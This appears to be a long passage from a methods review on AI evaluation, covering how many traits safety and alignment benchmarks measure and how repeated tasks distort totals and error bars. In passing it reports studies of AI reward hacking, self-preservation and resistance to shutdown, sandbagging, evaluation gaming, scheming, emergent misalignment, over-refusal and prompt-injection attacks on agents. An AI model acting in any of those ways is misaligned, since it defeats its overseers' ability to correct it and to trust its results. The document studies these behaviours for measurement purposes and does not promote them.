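where $r$ is the correlation between two items and $p$ is the correlation left between them after accounting for all the other items. A high value means that items share enough variation for factor analysis to be worthwhile. It does not show how many factors there are. For example, take 20 tests in two groups of ten, with correlations of 0.5 within each group and zero between the groups. There are plainly two factors, but the KMO is 0.96.

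The other statistic, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the second largest, is more relevant. It was 7.37, which is good evidence of a dominant dimension in these data. In the example with 20 tests, the ratio would be 1. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, the ratio was 3.31, barely above the researchers' cutoff of 3, and they call the result borderline. It may understate the shared dimension, because they collected one response per prompt instead of ten. In their simulations of a single shared trait, the first component accounted for 73% of the variation with ten responses per prompt but only 24% with one.

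Zhang and colleagues have further evidence that harm categories matter little. After they accounted for a single trait, the average remaining correlation was 0.027 between prompts in the same category and 0.004 between prompts in different categories. This is probably their strongest argument against treating MultiJail's 18 categories as 18 task types.

The choice of models makes the result less general. The 61 configurations come from only 16 models from five companies, most of them run with four sampling settings. Sixteen configurations are versions of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe responses up to 28.1% of the time, while no configuration from another company exceeded 12%. One group that is much less safe on almost everything will produce a strong first dimension, much as differences in model size do in capability data. Repeating the analysis without Grok would help check whether that happened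 here.

The conclusion also depends on the choice of prompts. MultiJail has no over-refusal test, so it can't show whether strict models are also better at recognizing harmless requests. The researchers had GPT-5.2 rate the wording of the 315 prompts, and it rated 45 as benign or mostly harmless. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Refusing such a prompt still counts as safe. The results therefore better support the conclusion that refusal of these prompts is mostly one-dimensional than a conclusion about safety in general.

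Even for refusal, a single trait does not fully explain the variation in results. If models differed only in strictness, they should largely agree on which categories are hardest. Their agreement was moderate, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.46 between any two configurations.

### How far the studies conflict

The IRT study of eight benchmarks assumes that HarmBench measures one ability, but the HarmBench audit rejects that assumption. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran an item-level analysis without the assumption, but they summarized its results by benchmark, which would not reveal a division within HarmBench.

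The conflict is smaller than it appears because the two studies probably used different items. The IRT study has 296 HarmBench items, close to the 298 in the audit when copyright requests are excluded. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues discarded only 188 items across all eight benchmarks, so they most likely left out the copyright requests, the part of HarmBench least like the rest, from the start.

For what remains, a single score is a reasonable approximation. If standard and contextual refusal correlate at 0.785, their equally weighted average correlates at about 0.94 with each. An evaluator who wants to rank models by strictness would lose little by combining the two scores. Someone who needs to know whether a longer scenario can get a particular model to comply should still look at the contextual score separately.

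Research on model internals is similarly mixed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found that different kinds of refusal have distinct representations with a shared core, yet affect behavior much as a single control would.

A shared tendency across categories helps predict which models refuse more, but models can still fail more often in some categories than in others. In the MultiJail data, 97.8% of responses to requests for personal information were safe, compared with 86.5% for child abuse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that models also protect some demographic groups less than others, possibly because safety training data contain too few examples of abuse aimed at groups such as disabled people. An evaluator who dropped such a category because it ranks models in the usual order would miss failures that most of the models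 share.

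## Whether honesty, manipulation and agent-safety tests measure one trait

People want a safe model to refuse harmful requests, but also to tell the truth, accept correction, avoid manipulating users, and behave well when it can send emails or run code. If models that do well on one of these tests reliably do well on the others, an evaluator could learn a lot from a few tests. Three studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether they do.

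### A general alignment factor

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios, many of which put the model under pressure over several turns. In one, an entrepreneur wants help polishing the finances of a business that loses $90 on every customer. When the model objects, the entrepreneur cites famous startups and then a past fundraising success. The model does well if it sticks to its assessment. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, with higher scores for better behavior.

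Petrova and Burden ran a principal component analysis on the models' average scores for each of the 37 behaviors the scenarios cover. The average correlation between two behaviors was 0.54, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. The first component accounted for 60.2% of the variation and the second for 7.8%. They call the first component a general alignment factor, by analogy with Spearman's general factor.

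| Behavior tested | Loading on first component | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding strategic deception | 0.963 | 2.96 |
| Refusing to help with long-term sabotage | 0.928 | 3.12 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 0.885 | 3.07 |
| Protecting private data | 0.809 | 2.56 |
| Refusing harmful content | 0.663 | 4.65 |
| Resisting prefill attacks | 0.493 | 3.17 |
| Accepting correction | 0.468 | 4.60 |
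| Not gaming evaluations | 0.365 | 4.83 |
| Not underperforming on purpose | 0.232 | 4.83 |

The two lowest loadings in the table are weak evidence of separate traits, because nearly every model scored close to 5 on those behaviors.

Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative loading, −0.113. With only 24 models, a correlation this weak could easily be chance, so it is safest to treat self-preservation as unrelated to the other behaviors. Petrova and Burden interpret the loading to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. But their rubric gives a 5 to a model that supports keeping its own kill switch, so a negative loading would mean that models that behave better elsewhere are slightly worse at accepting shutdown.

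Having fewer models than behaviors weakens the analysis but does not invalidate it. In a parallel analysis, the first eigenvalue was 22.28, compared with 5.34 for the 95th percentile of random data, so the small sample does not explain the dominant component.

The same analysis is much weaker evidence that there is *only* one factor. The random data's components share 37 units of variance, but the real data have only 14.7 left after the first component. A real second factor could therefore easily explain less variance than the second component of the random data.

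The choice of models also affects the result. Anthropic's three models scored between 4.33 and 4.66 overall and Mistral's three between 2.92 and 3.16, and these six models account for about two-thirds of the variation in overall scores. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that a general factor could partly reflect how much effort each company puts into safety training of every kind.

Capability could explain some of it too. Across 19 models, the factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.88, so capability might account for between a sixth and more than three-quarters of the variation in the factor.

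Petrova and Burden suggest that future evaluations could use a few well-chosen behaviors as proxies for the rest. That might work for ranking models, but it would miss some serious weaknesses. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked in the middle overall, with scores of 3.69 and 3.66, but scored only 1.67 and 1.56 on protecting users' privacy. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the top model, scored 3.36 on prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

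### One judge for every score

A judge's taste can create a general factor by itself. Suppose the 37 behaviors are unrelated, but the judge likes some models' writing and marks them up on everything. If this preference adds variance $B$ to each behavior's scores and real differences between models add variance $V$, any two behaviors will correlate at

$$r = \frac{B}{B+V}.$$

A preference responsible for 54% of the variance would be enough to produce the average correlation that Petrova and Burden found.

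A bias that large is less implausible than it sounds, because averaging increases a small bias's share of the variance. Each behavior has about 24 scenarios, and averaging over them mostly cancels out luck on individual conversations but not a preference for a model's style. If the preference accounted for 4% of the variance in single scores and luck for the other 96%, the preference would account for half of the variance in the averages, because $0.04/(0.04 + 0.96/24) = 0.5$.

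Petrova and Burden checked their judge. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human rating on 50 conversations, and at 0.77 with GPT-5.2's scores and 0.72 with Gemini 3 Pro's on about 450. It also favored Claude models no more than the other two judges did. These results rule out a grossly unreliable judge, but a bias of 4% could easily go unnoticed.

The judge and the human raters agreed much less about which specific failures made a conversation bad. Their agreement was only 0.11, where 1 is perfect. This could be because the judge relies partly on an overall impression or because the criteria are vaguely worded.

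*The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one judge scored sycophancy and truthfulness in a single call and the two scores correlated at 0.40. The researchers treat this as a pattern within one evaluator, not as independent evidence that the two problems go together. Petrova and Burden's judge applied criteria specific to each scenario, which should reduce such spillover between scores.

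Adding more AI judges may not solve the problem, because averaging their ratings does not remove a bias they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behavior tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same responses did not.

Human raters have a similar problem, which psychologists call the halo effect. A good overall impression raises their scores for separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared AI and human scores for several qualities of the same essays. On one set of essays, the median halo was 0.19 for the AI judges, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. A better remedy than human raters is to use different graders for different behaviors and, where possible,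 a program that checks what the model did.

### Weak correlations among OpenAI's models

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement between tests. They compared 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment evaluations with various formats and graders. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. Shuffling the scores gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029, so the correlation is probably real, but a model's rank on one test is a very weak predictor of its rank on another.

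The first component accounted for 28.2% of the variation. With only 13 models, chance alone would give a share of between 15.3% and 20.8%. The researchers then removed the part of each score that capability predicted. The average correlation fell to 0.063, but the first component's share barely changed, at 28.8%.

Scores on EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks were not strongly correlated, even though both measure reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. From these results alone, an evaluator might reasonably conclude that alignment is a collection of mostly separate behaviors.

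### Training on good behavior

The same researchers then ran an experiment that suggests the opposite. They used a language model to write realistic conversations that test 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains, including law, education and health. They trained one model by reinforcement learning on a mix of 5% these conversations and 95% ordinary training data. A comparison model had the same starting point and amount of compute but trained only on ordinary data. Other versions served as controls.

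| Material in the 5% | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | 53 outside evaluations | 44 improved, by 9.1 points on average over all 53; 3 got significantly worse |
| Health only | 19 non-health evaluations | 17 improved, by 11.3 points on average over all 19 |
| All domains except health and science | Health and mental health | Similar gains to the version with all domains |
| All domains, but with rewards for general helpfulness | 10 representative evaluations | No significant improvement |

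The health-only version is the strictest test of transfer between subjects. On impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The version rewarded for general helpfulness trained on the same conversations but did not show the same gains, so training on ethical dilemmas was not enough to produce them. With the original reward, 7 of those 10 evaluations improved significantly.

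This is stronger evidence of a shared cause than a correlation across models from different companies, which differ in many ways. These two models differ only in a small part of their training, so when that one change improves so many tests, the tests are probably linked. Transfer tests are more informative about capabilities for the same reason.

The weak correlations are consistent with this. Suppose each score is the sum of a shared tendency and something specific to the test. Suppose also that, across OpenAI's models, the shared part has a standard deviation of 3 points and the specific part has a standard deviation of 9. The correlation between two tests is then $9/(9+81) = 0.1$. Training that raises the shared tendency by 10 points would still raise every score by 10 points.

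It is less clear how much of the measured gain reflects better judgment. The trained model refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and refusing is sometimes the safe answer. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models on prompts that both answered, and the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. But the average gain, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.20 on the seven evaluations that directly test the trained traits and 0.06 on the other 13. It was roughly zero on the tests of scheming and of deception in the model's written reasoning.

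The gains were also smaller on realistic data. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations take their prompts from real use of OpenAI's products. Fourteen of the 16 improved, but the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. The trained model may also have been more competent in general, since its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a hard software test, rose from 23.4% to 30.5%.

A bigger limit is that the data was restricted to one subject, health, but not to one kind of good behavior. The experiment is good evidence that a model can carry good behavior learned in medical conversations over to programming, but it does not establish that honesty and openness to correction are the same trait.

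### Training one trait at a time

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, come closer to testing that. They raised one trait at a time in three open models, by prompting or by training, and measured the effect on 24 traits. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as much as the target.

Training a model to claim that it was sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations on the study's scale. Training it to be more cooperative also made it more willing to help with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations, which would not happen if "good behavior" were a single trait.

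A factor analysis of 19 of the traits gave three factors, which together accounted for about half of the variation and appeared in all three models. One grouped power-seeking with narcissism and sycophancy, another contrasted kindness with spite, and the third grouped honesty with cooperation. Self-preservation was again unrelated to the rest, with a loading of −0.07 on its closest factor.

Not all of the spillover reflects links between traits. Hunter and colleagues could predict much of it from the average effect of training on other traits. One model also tended to drift back towards its state before it was trained as an assistant, so some of what looks like transfer may just be the effects of earlier training wearing off.

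The harmful counterpart of OpenAI's result is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave more widely. In the original experiment, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then began giving violent advice on unrelated subjects. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this spread in one 14-billion-parameter model, but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. A seemingly rapid recovery also largely disappeared once they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers.

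None of OpenAI's controls described above compares answer lengths, so its experiment should get the same check. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also found that misalignment spread less to prompts that were further from the training data in the original model's internal representations.

The bad behavior also doesn't always take the same form. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Scores on the usual eight-question test of emergent misalignment correlated strongly (0.84) with the average change across these behaviors, but left 40.5% of the variation in the separate behaviors unexplained. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior,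 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase.

Domingues and colleagues are therefore fairly close to a middle position, in which one number describes how much a model has changed but not what it has started doing.

### Four agent-safety benchmarks that disagree

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found no agreement between four tests of AI agents. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks when a user asks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules under pressure to meet performance targets.

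Here are the unsafe rates for five of the twelve models.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Li and colleagues summarized the agreement with Kendall's $W$. If $m$ benchmarks each rank $n$ models, and $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks, then without ties

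$$W = \frac{12\sum (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)},$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of those sums. $W$ is 1 when all the benchmarks give the same order. They report a value of 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmarks disagreed slightly more than chance would predict. (Recalculating from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank and a correction for ties, gives about 0.19, which leads to the same conclusion.)

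By contrast, AgentDojo's results were consistent across its four sets of tasks, which cover banking, Slack, travel and office work. The rank correlations between these sets ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. A model that followed hidden instructions in one setting usually did so in the others.

The data are too limited to establish that safety has four independent dimensions, though Li and colleagues consider the result consistent with that. Ten of the 11 models in the calculation scored zero on InjecAgent, and Grok's 2% is a single failure in 50 attempts, so one response determined that benchmark's ranking. On AgentDojo, three models failed every time, so the benchmark cannot rank them against each other. On AgentHarm, the difference between 4% and 12% is four tasks out of 50.

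The low agreement is not due to InjecAgent alone. Without it, the published scores for the other three benchmarks give a $W$ of about 0.19, below the 0.33 that unrelated rankings would average.

Two benchmarks can be negatively correlated and still measure the same trait, if that trait helps on one and hurts on the other. In the strongest correlation between any two benchmarks (−0.53), models that followed injected instructions more often on AgentDojo tended to break fewer rules on ODCV-Bench, though the result was not significant after a correction for testing six pairs. A general tendency to follow instructions could explain this pattern, because it would make a model obey both the rules it was given and commands hidden in an email.

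### Many benchmarks with one design

Li and colleagues also surveyed 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found that a well-covered category can still contain very similar tests. Nine of them focus on risks from several agents interacting. All nine run in sandboxes (isolated test environments) with only a limited set of tools, and six measure safety without measuring whether the agents are still useful.

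Memory risks show the same pattern. All six memory-risk benchmarks involve attacks through the agent's environment and check whether a particular attack succeeded. None tests a more ordinary failure, in which an agent summarizes a long conversation to save space and leaves out an instruction to ask before acting.

### How the findings can fit together

The studies compared different models under different conditions, so the general factor, OpenAI's weak correlations and the disagreement between agent benchmarks could all be real.

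OpenAI's models probably vary less in overall alignment than models from nine companies. Petrova and Burden's scores range from 2.92 to 4.66, but the two models in their sample within the range OpenAI studied, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, scored 4.53 and 4.28. If the standard deviation of a shared tendency shrank to about a third and nothing else changed, an average correlation of 0.54 would fall to roughly 0.11. That drop almost exactly matches the difference between the two studies, though they also used different tests.

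Different graders could explain part of the same difference. One judge scored everything in the study with the strongest correlations. OpenAI's evaluations used various graders, and the agent benchmarks used an AI judge, automatic checks of the agent's actions, and a panel of four judges.

The source of pressure probably matters as well. Results agree closely across AgentDojo's four settings, which have different subjects but the same kind of attack. They don't agree across the four agent benchmarks, where the pressure comes from a malicious user, hidden instructions or a tempting target. OpenAI's health experiment also suggests that a change of subject hinders good behavior fairly little. The kind of pressure may therefore distinguish task types in alignment tests better than the topic does.

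Petrova and Burden have released their scenarios and scores, so other researchers could tell some of these explanations apart with fairly little work. They could repeat the factor analysis without Anthropic's and Mistral's models, or run the scenarios again with a different judge for each behavior. If the average correlation stayed near 0.5 after both changes, the case for a general alignment trait would be much stronger.

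## How repeated skills distort totals and error bars

Developers and leaderboards usually average the scores from all of a suite's tests, whether or not the tests measure the same trait. If the suite tests one skill many times, that skill gets extra weight in the average. The repetition also makes the average look more precise than it is.

Suppose Model A solves 95% of the items in each of the invented suite's eighteen arithmetic tasks, but only 20% in both handwriting and chess. It averages 87.5% over the twenty tasks and 45% over the three skills. Model B solves 60% in arithmetic, 80% in handwriting and 70% in chess, so it averages 61.5% over tasks and 70% over skills. Averaging over skills instead of tasks turns Model A's 26-point lead into a 25-point deficit.

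Whether either average is correct depends on what the score is for. A bookkeeping firm whose work is 90% arithmetic should use the first average, while an archive should probably use neither, because it needs handwriting far more than chess. Model A leads when arithmetic has more than 61% of the total weight and handwriting and chess split the rest equally. Arithmetic has 90% of the weight in this suite only because the designers wrote eighteen word problems.

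### Rankings that change with the weights

Sha and Zhao tested how much benchmark weights affect the ranking on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which orders 4,576 models by their average score on six benchmarks. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights, with every possible division of the total equally likely. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. The top model changed in 12% of draws when the weights were close to equal and in 63% when they were very uneven.

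They also removed MMLU-Pro, which ranks models almost exactly as BBH does. The original leader, which ranked only 441st on MATH, fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. But nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten, and only about 3% of model pairs changed order. The leaderboard is therefore a fairly good guide to which models are strong, but a poor guide to which one is best.

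The ranking is fragile because the benchmarks rank the models differently and the leaders' averages are close. If all six benchmarks ranked the models identically, no choice of weights could change the leader. Sha and Zhao blame redundancy, which is only partly right, because redundancy affects which of the conflicting rankings gets more weight. BBH and MMLU-Pro together have a third of the total weight, but BBH alone has only a fifth once MMLU-Pro is removed.

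*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* ran a similar test without removing any data, replacing each of its two closest pairs of benchmarks with the pair's average. This reduced the weight on pointing from two-twelfths to one-tenth, and 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places in the ranking. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight places, and GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine. The audit does not present the new ranking as correct, since merging pairs is also a choice.

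### Fewer independent items than the count suggests

A test's margin of error normally shrinks as the test gets longer, because good and bad luck on separate items tends to cancel out. Luck cancels out less when items share a source or a skill. If a model misreads a document that ten questions depend on, it may get all ten wrong.

Let a test have $n$ items in groups of size $m$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between one model's results on two items from the same group, and assume that items from different groups are unrelated. If each result has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average is

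$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr).$$

The part in brackets comes from the other $m-1$ items in each item's group. The test is therefore as precise as one with fewer, fully independent items:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For 500 items in ten groups of 50, with $\rho = 0.3$, the effective sample size is $500/15.7$, or about 32. If the model scores 80%, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, but the correct figure is 7.1. The 95% margin of error grows from about ±3.5 points to about ±14.

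For this model, a correlation of 0.3 means that the pass rates of different groups have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. Adding items to the same ten groups barely raises the effective number of items, which is 33 with 1,000 items and can never exceed $10/0.3$. Dividing the original 500 items among twenty groups of 25 would raise it to 61.

These figures assume that the ten groups are a sample from a larger set of possible groups. If an evaluator cares only about those ten, differences between them are part of what is being measured rather than a source of error, and the standard error is about 1.5 points. A claim of breadth usually covers kinds of task that the suite does not contain, so the larger error applies.

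### Clustered errors and hierarchical models

Evaluators don't have to know $\rho$ in advance. A clustered standard error estimates the effect directly from the results:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}}\Bigl(\sum_{\text{items in group}}(x_i-\bar x)\Bigr)^2}.$$

The evaluator subtracts the model's average score $\bar x$ from each result $x_i$, adds up the differences within each group, and squares each group's sum. If a whole group is unusually hard, its differences are all negative, so the squared sum is large. The differences mostly cancel in a group of unrelated items.

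Statisticians had long used clustered standard errors in other fields when Miller explained how to apply them to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites Miller for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Tripling the standard error reduces precision as much as removing eight-ninths of the items.

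Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups, because each group contributes only one squared term to the sum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual normal-curve error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The example with 500 items is above that threshold, but its error bars are probably still unreliable because the items fall into only ten groups.

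When two models take the same test, the evaluator should apply the formula to the difference between their results on each item, so that groups that are hard for both models add little to the error. If the differences have a within-group correlation of only 0.02, the same 500 items are equivalent to about 250 independent ones for comparing the two models, even though they are equivalent to only 32 for estimating either model's score.

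The effective number of items, which describes the precision of one model's score, is easy to confuse with effective dimensionality, which describes how models differ from one another. A test of 1,000 similar sums could have 1,000 effective items, because a model that solves 80% of them may fail on a random fifth. Models would still differ consistently along only one direction. A test with one item for each of twenty unrelated skills covers many directions but measures each very imprecisely.

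A hierarchical model goes further than a clustered error by estimating how much groups differ and how much items differ within a group. The time-horizon tests from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, are an example. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with between one and 20 similar tasks (METR, 2026).

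METR calculates its margins of error by resampling. It randomly draws task families with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, and recalculates the time horizon. Repeating this many times gives a range that often runs from half the estimate to double it. Most of that uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. Leaving out the 34 public tasks, for instance, reduced Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of tasks about optimizing AI systems.

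Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a hierarchical model to results from 228 of these tasks. In it, a task's difficulty is

$$\text{difficulty} = f(\text{human time}) + \text{family effect} + \text{task effect},$$

where $f$ is a curve that the analysis estimates. Tasks in one family share a family effect, so twenty similar tasks provide plenty of evidence about their own family but little about families in general.

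The same problem arises with repeated attempts at one task. If attempts were independent given a task's length, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of eight tasks, so the hierarchical model gives repeated runs less weight.

Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on unseen families better than a version of METR's method did. This is limited evidence for family effects, because a simpler statistical model with the same kind of flexible curve and no family effects also beat METR's method. Much of the improvement was for AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the shape of the curve matters most.

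### Equal weights for groups and METR's compromise

A better error bar does not change the total. Evaluators who want to stop a repeated skill from dominating the total have to change the weights, and the result for the two invented models depends heavily on how they do it.

| Weighting | Share for arithmetic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each task | 90% | 87.5% | 61.5% |
| Square root of group size | 68% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
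| Nash averaging | 59% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Equal for each skill | 33% | 45.0% | 70.0% |

The simplest remedy is to average the tasks within each group and then average the groups. This assumes that the groups are correct and equally important. Splitting one group in two doubles its weight, as it did for long-term memory in *A Definition of AGI*, so the total now depends on how the tasks are divided into groups instead of how many tasks each group has. Averaging by group can also make the total noisier. If every task in the invented suite has the same amount of independent noise, the average over skills has more than twice the standard error of the average over tasks, because just two tasks have two-thirds of the weight.

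METR compromises by weighting each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks has a total weight of 4, compared with 16 if all tasks counted equally and 1 if all families did. These weights determine how much each task influences the curve METR uses to calculate the time horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian explain that equal weights for tasks suit questions about a randomly chosen task, while equal weights for families suit questions about a randomly chosen family. METR's square-root weighting falls between the two and does not correspond exactly to either question. Nguyen and Fithian call it a heuristic, but there is a reasonable statistical case for it. The most precise average over families weights each family by its effective number of items. For a family of 16 with a within-family correlation of 0.2, that number is $16/(1+15\times0.2)=4$, the same as METR's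 weight.

The choice seems to matter less for time horizons than for the invented suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calculated time horizons by a simpler method without these weights. The results were usually within 25% of the originals, and METR thinks the weights account for most of the difference. A 25% difference is small compared with the margin of error, which often runs from half to double the estimate.

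These weights belong to Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including designing new AI evaluations. A square-root rule can limit the influence of a large family of coding tasks, but it doesn't determine how much coding should count relative to research judgment.

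### Ratings that ignore copies

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* to handle duplicates without anyone having to find them first. The method treats evaluation as a game between two imaginary players. One chooses a mix of models to maximize the score, and the other chooses a mix of tasks to minimize it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly. Each model's rating is its average score under the equilibrium task weights.

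In the invented suite, the task player puts 59% of the weight on arithmetic and 41% on chess. The eighteen identical arithmetic tasks split the 59%, so each gets about 3.3%. If the suite had only one arithmetic task, that task would get the whole 59%, and the models' ratings would be the same.

The example also shows why an evaluator might not want these weights. Handwriting gets no weight, because Model B is better at it than at chess and Model A is equally bad at both. The two models tie, although few people would consider them interchangeable. If the evaluator removed Model B, the task player would move all the weight to handwriting and chess, and Model A's rating would fall from 64.1% to 20%.

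Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human tied with the best AI agents, which had previously appeared better than people. They concluded that the collection had too many games that suited the agents of the time. That is plausible, but the method gives more weight to games that are hard for the strongest agents, so it tends to shrink any lead that depends on doing well at most games.

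They acknowledge other limits. The method takes control of the weights away from the user, and it can't detect differences between tasks that don't affect the models in the data. A tiny change in the scores can also make the weights jump. In one of their examples with three agents, two agents share the weight equally until a small change gives all of it to one of them.

Real duplicates are rarely exact, and *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that protection against exact copies guarantees nothing once a copy differs even slightly. It instead sets weights using the distances between tasks, so that near-copies share weight too. This requires choosing a distance measure, and measures based on wording, demand profiles or score correlations can give different results.

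Nash averaging also works only for two players with directly opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended protection against copies to games with more players and mixed interests. The paper describes Chatbot Arena as a three-player game in which two players choose models and one chooses a prompt. Anyone can submit prompts there, so a model's supporters could submit many near-identical questions that it answers well. Exact repeats would not improve the model's score under a rating that ignores copies.

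The method looks for a joint plan that no player would gain by abandoning. A model's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who always picks that model instead of following the plan, so the best possible rating is zero. The algorithm first makes the largest gain from abandoning the plan as low as possible. It then fixes the ratings of the choices that prevent any further reduction and repeats the process for the rest. The ratings are unique and a computer can find them efficiently, but an evaluator must still choose the prompt player's goal. Rewarding hard prompts could give different ratings from rewarding prompts that separate the models.

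Some ranking methods protect against copied models but not repeated tasks. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo ratings can change when someone adds near-copies of a competitor. A voting method called Ranked Pairs keeps the same winner when this happens. But if each task is a voter, repeating a task adds another vote for the same ranking, so Ranked Pairs does not correct for the eighteen word problems.

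### Profiles, and reasons to keep repeated tests

An evaluator can avoid choosing weights by reporting a score for each group. Model A's profile is 95%, 20% and 20%, and Model B's is 60%, 80% and 70%. The bookkeeping firm and the archive can each apply their own weights, and both can see Model A's two scores of 20%, which an average of 87.5% wouldn't show. The evaluator still has to choose sensible groups and report a margin of error for each score. When each model is better at something, the profiles accurately show no single winner, though this makes the models harder to rank on a leaderboard.

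Repeated tests are also worth keeping for a profile, because they make each group's score more precise. In the example with ten groups, cutting each group from 50 items to five would reduce the effective number of items only from 32 to 23, so the total would be only somewhat less precise. But the standard error for a group with a true pass rate of 80% would rise from about 6 points to 18, which would make the profile almost useless.

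If two whole benchmarks measure exactly the same skill and each has a reliability of 0.6, their average has a reliability of 0.75. Deleting one as redundant would lose that improvement. Averaging the two into a single column, as the physical AI audit did, keeps the extra precision without counting the skill twice.

Counting a skill many times is sometimes right. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) deliberately avoids methods that ignore repeated tasks, because such methods leave evaluators no way to give important tasks more weight. If customers ask a model to repair software a thousand times for every time they ask it to read old handwriting, a test of average usefulness should reflect that. But repetition measures demand only if the evaluator took the proportions from real use, since the number of benchmarks on a subject is poor evidence of how often anyone needs it.

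## How to decide what counts as a distinct type and word the claim

The number of task types in a suite depends on what people will use the result for, as do the weights in its total score. One overall MMLU-Pro score is enough for picking the strongest model, but a publisher of history textbooks also needs the history score, because a model can rank first in history and still get a third of the history questions wrong.

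An evaluator can decide on types in five steps.

1. Write down the claim, the tasks it covers and the decision it will inform.
2. Draft the types from the items' content and the abilities they demand, before looking at any scores.
3. Set aside noisy and saturated tests, then check the draft against item-level scores from a stated set of models.
4. Run transfer tests if the claim is about new kinds of work or the effects of training.
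5. Report the types, how much they overlap, and what the suite leaves out.

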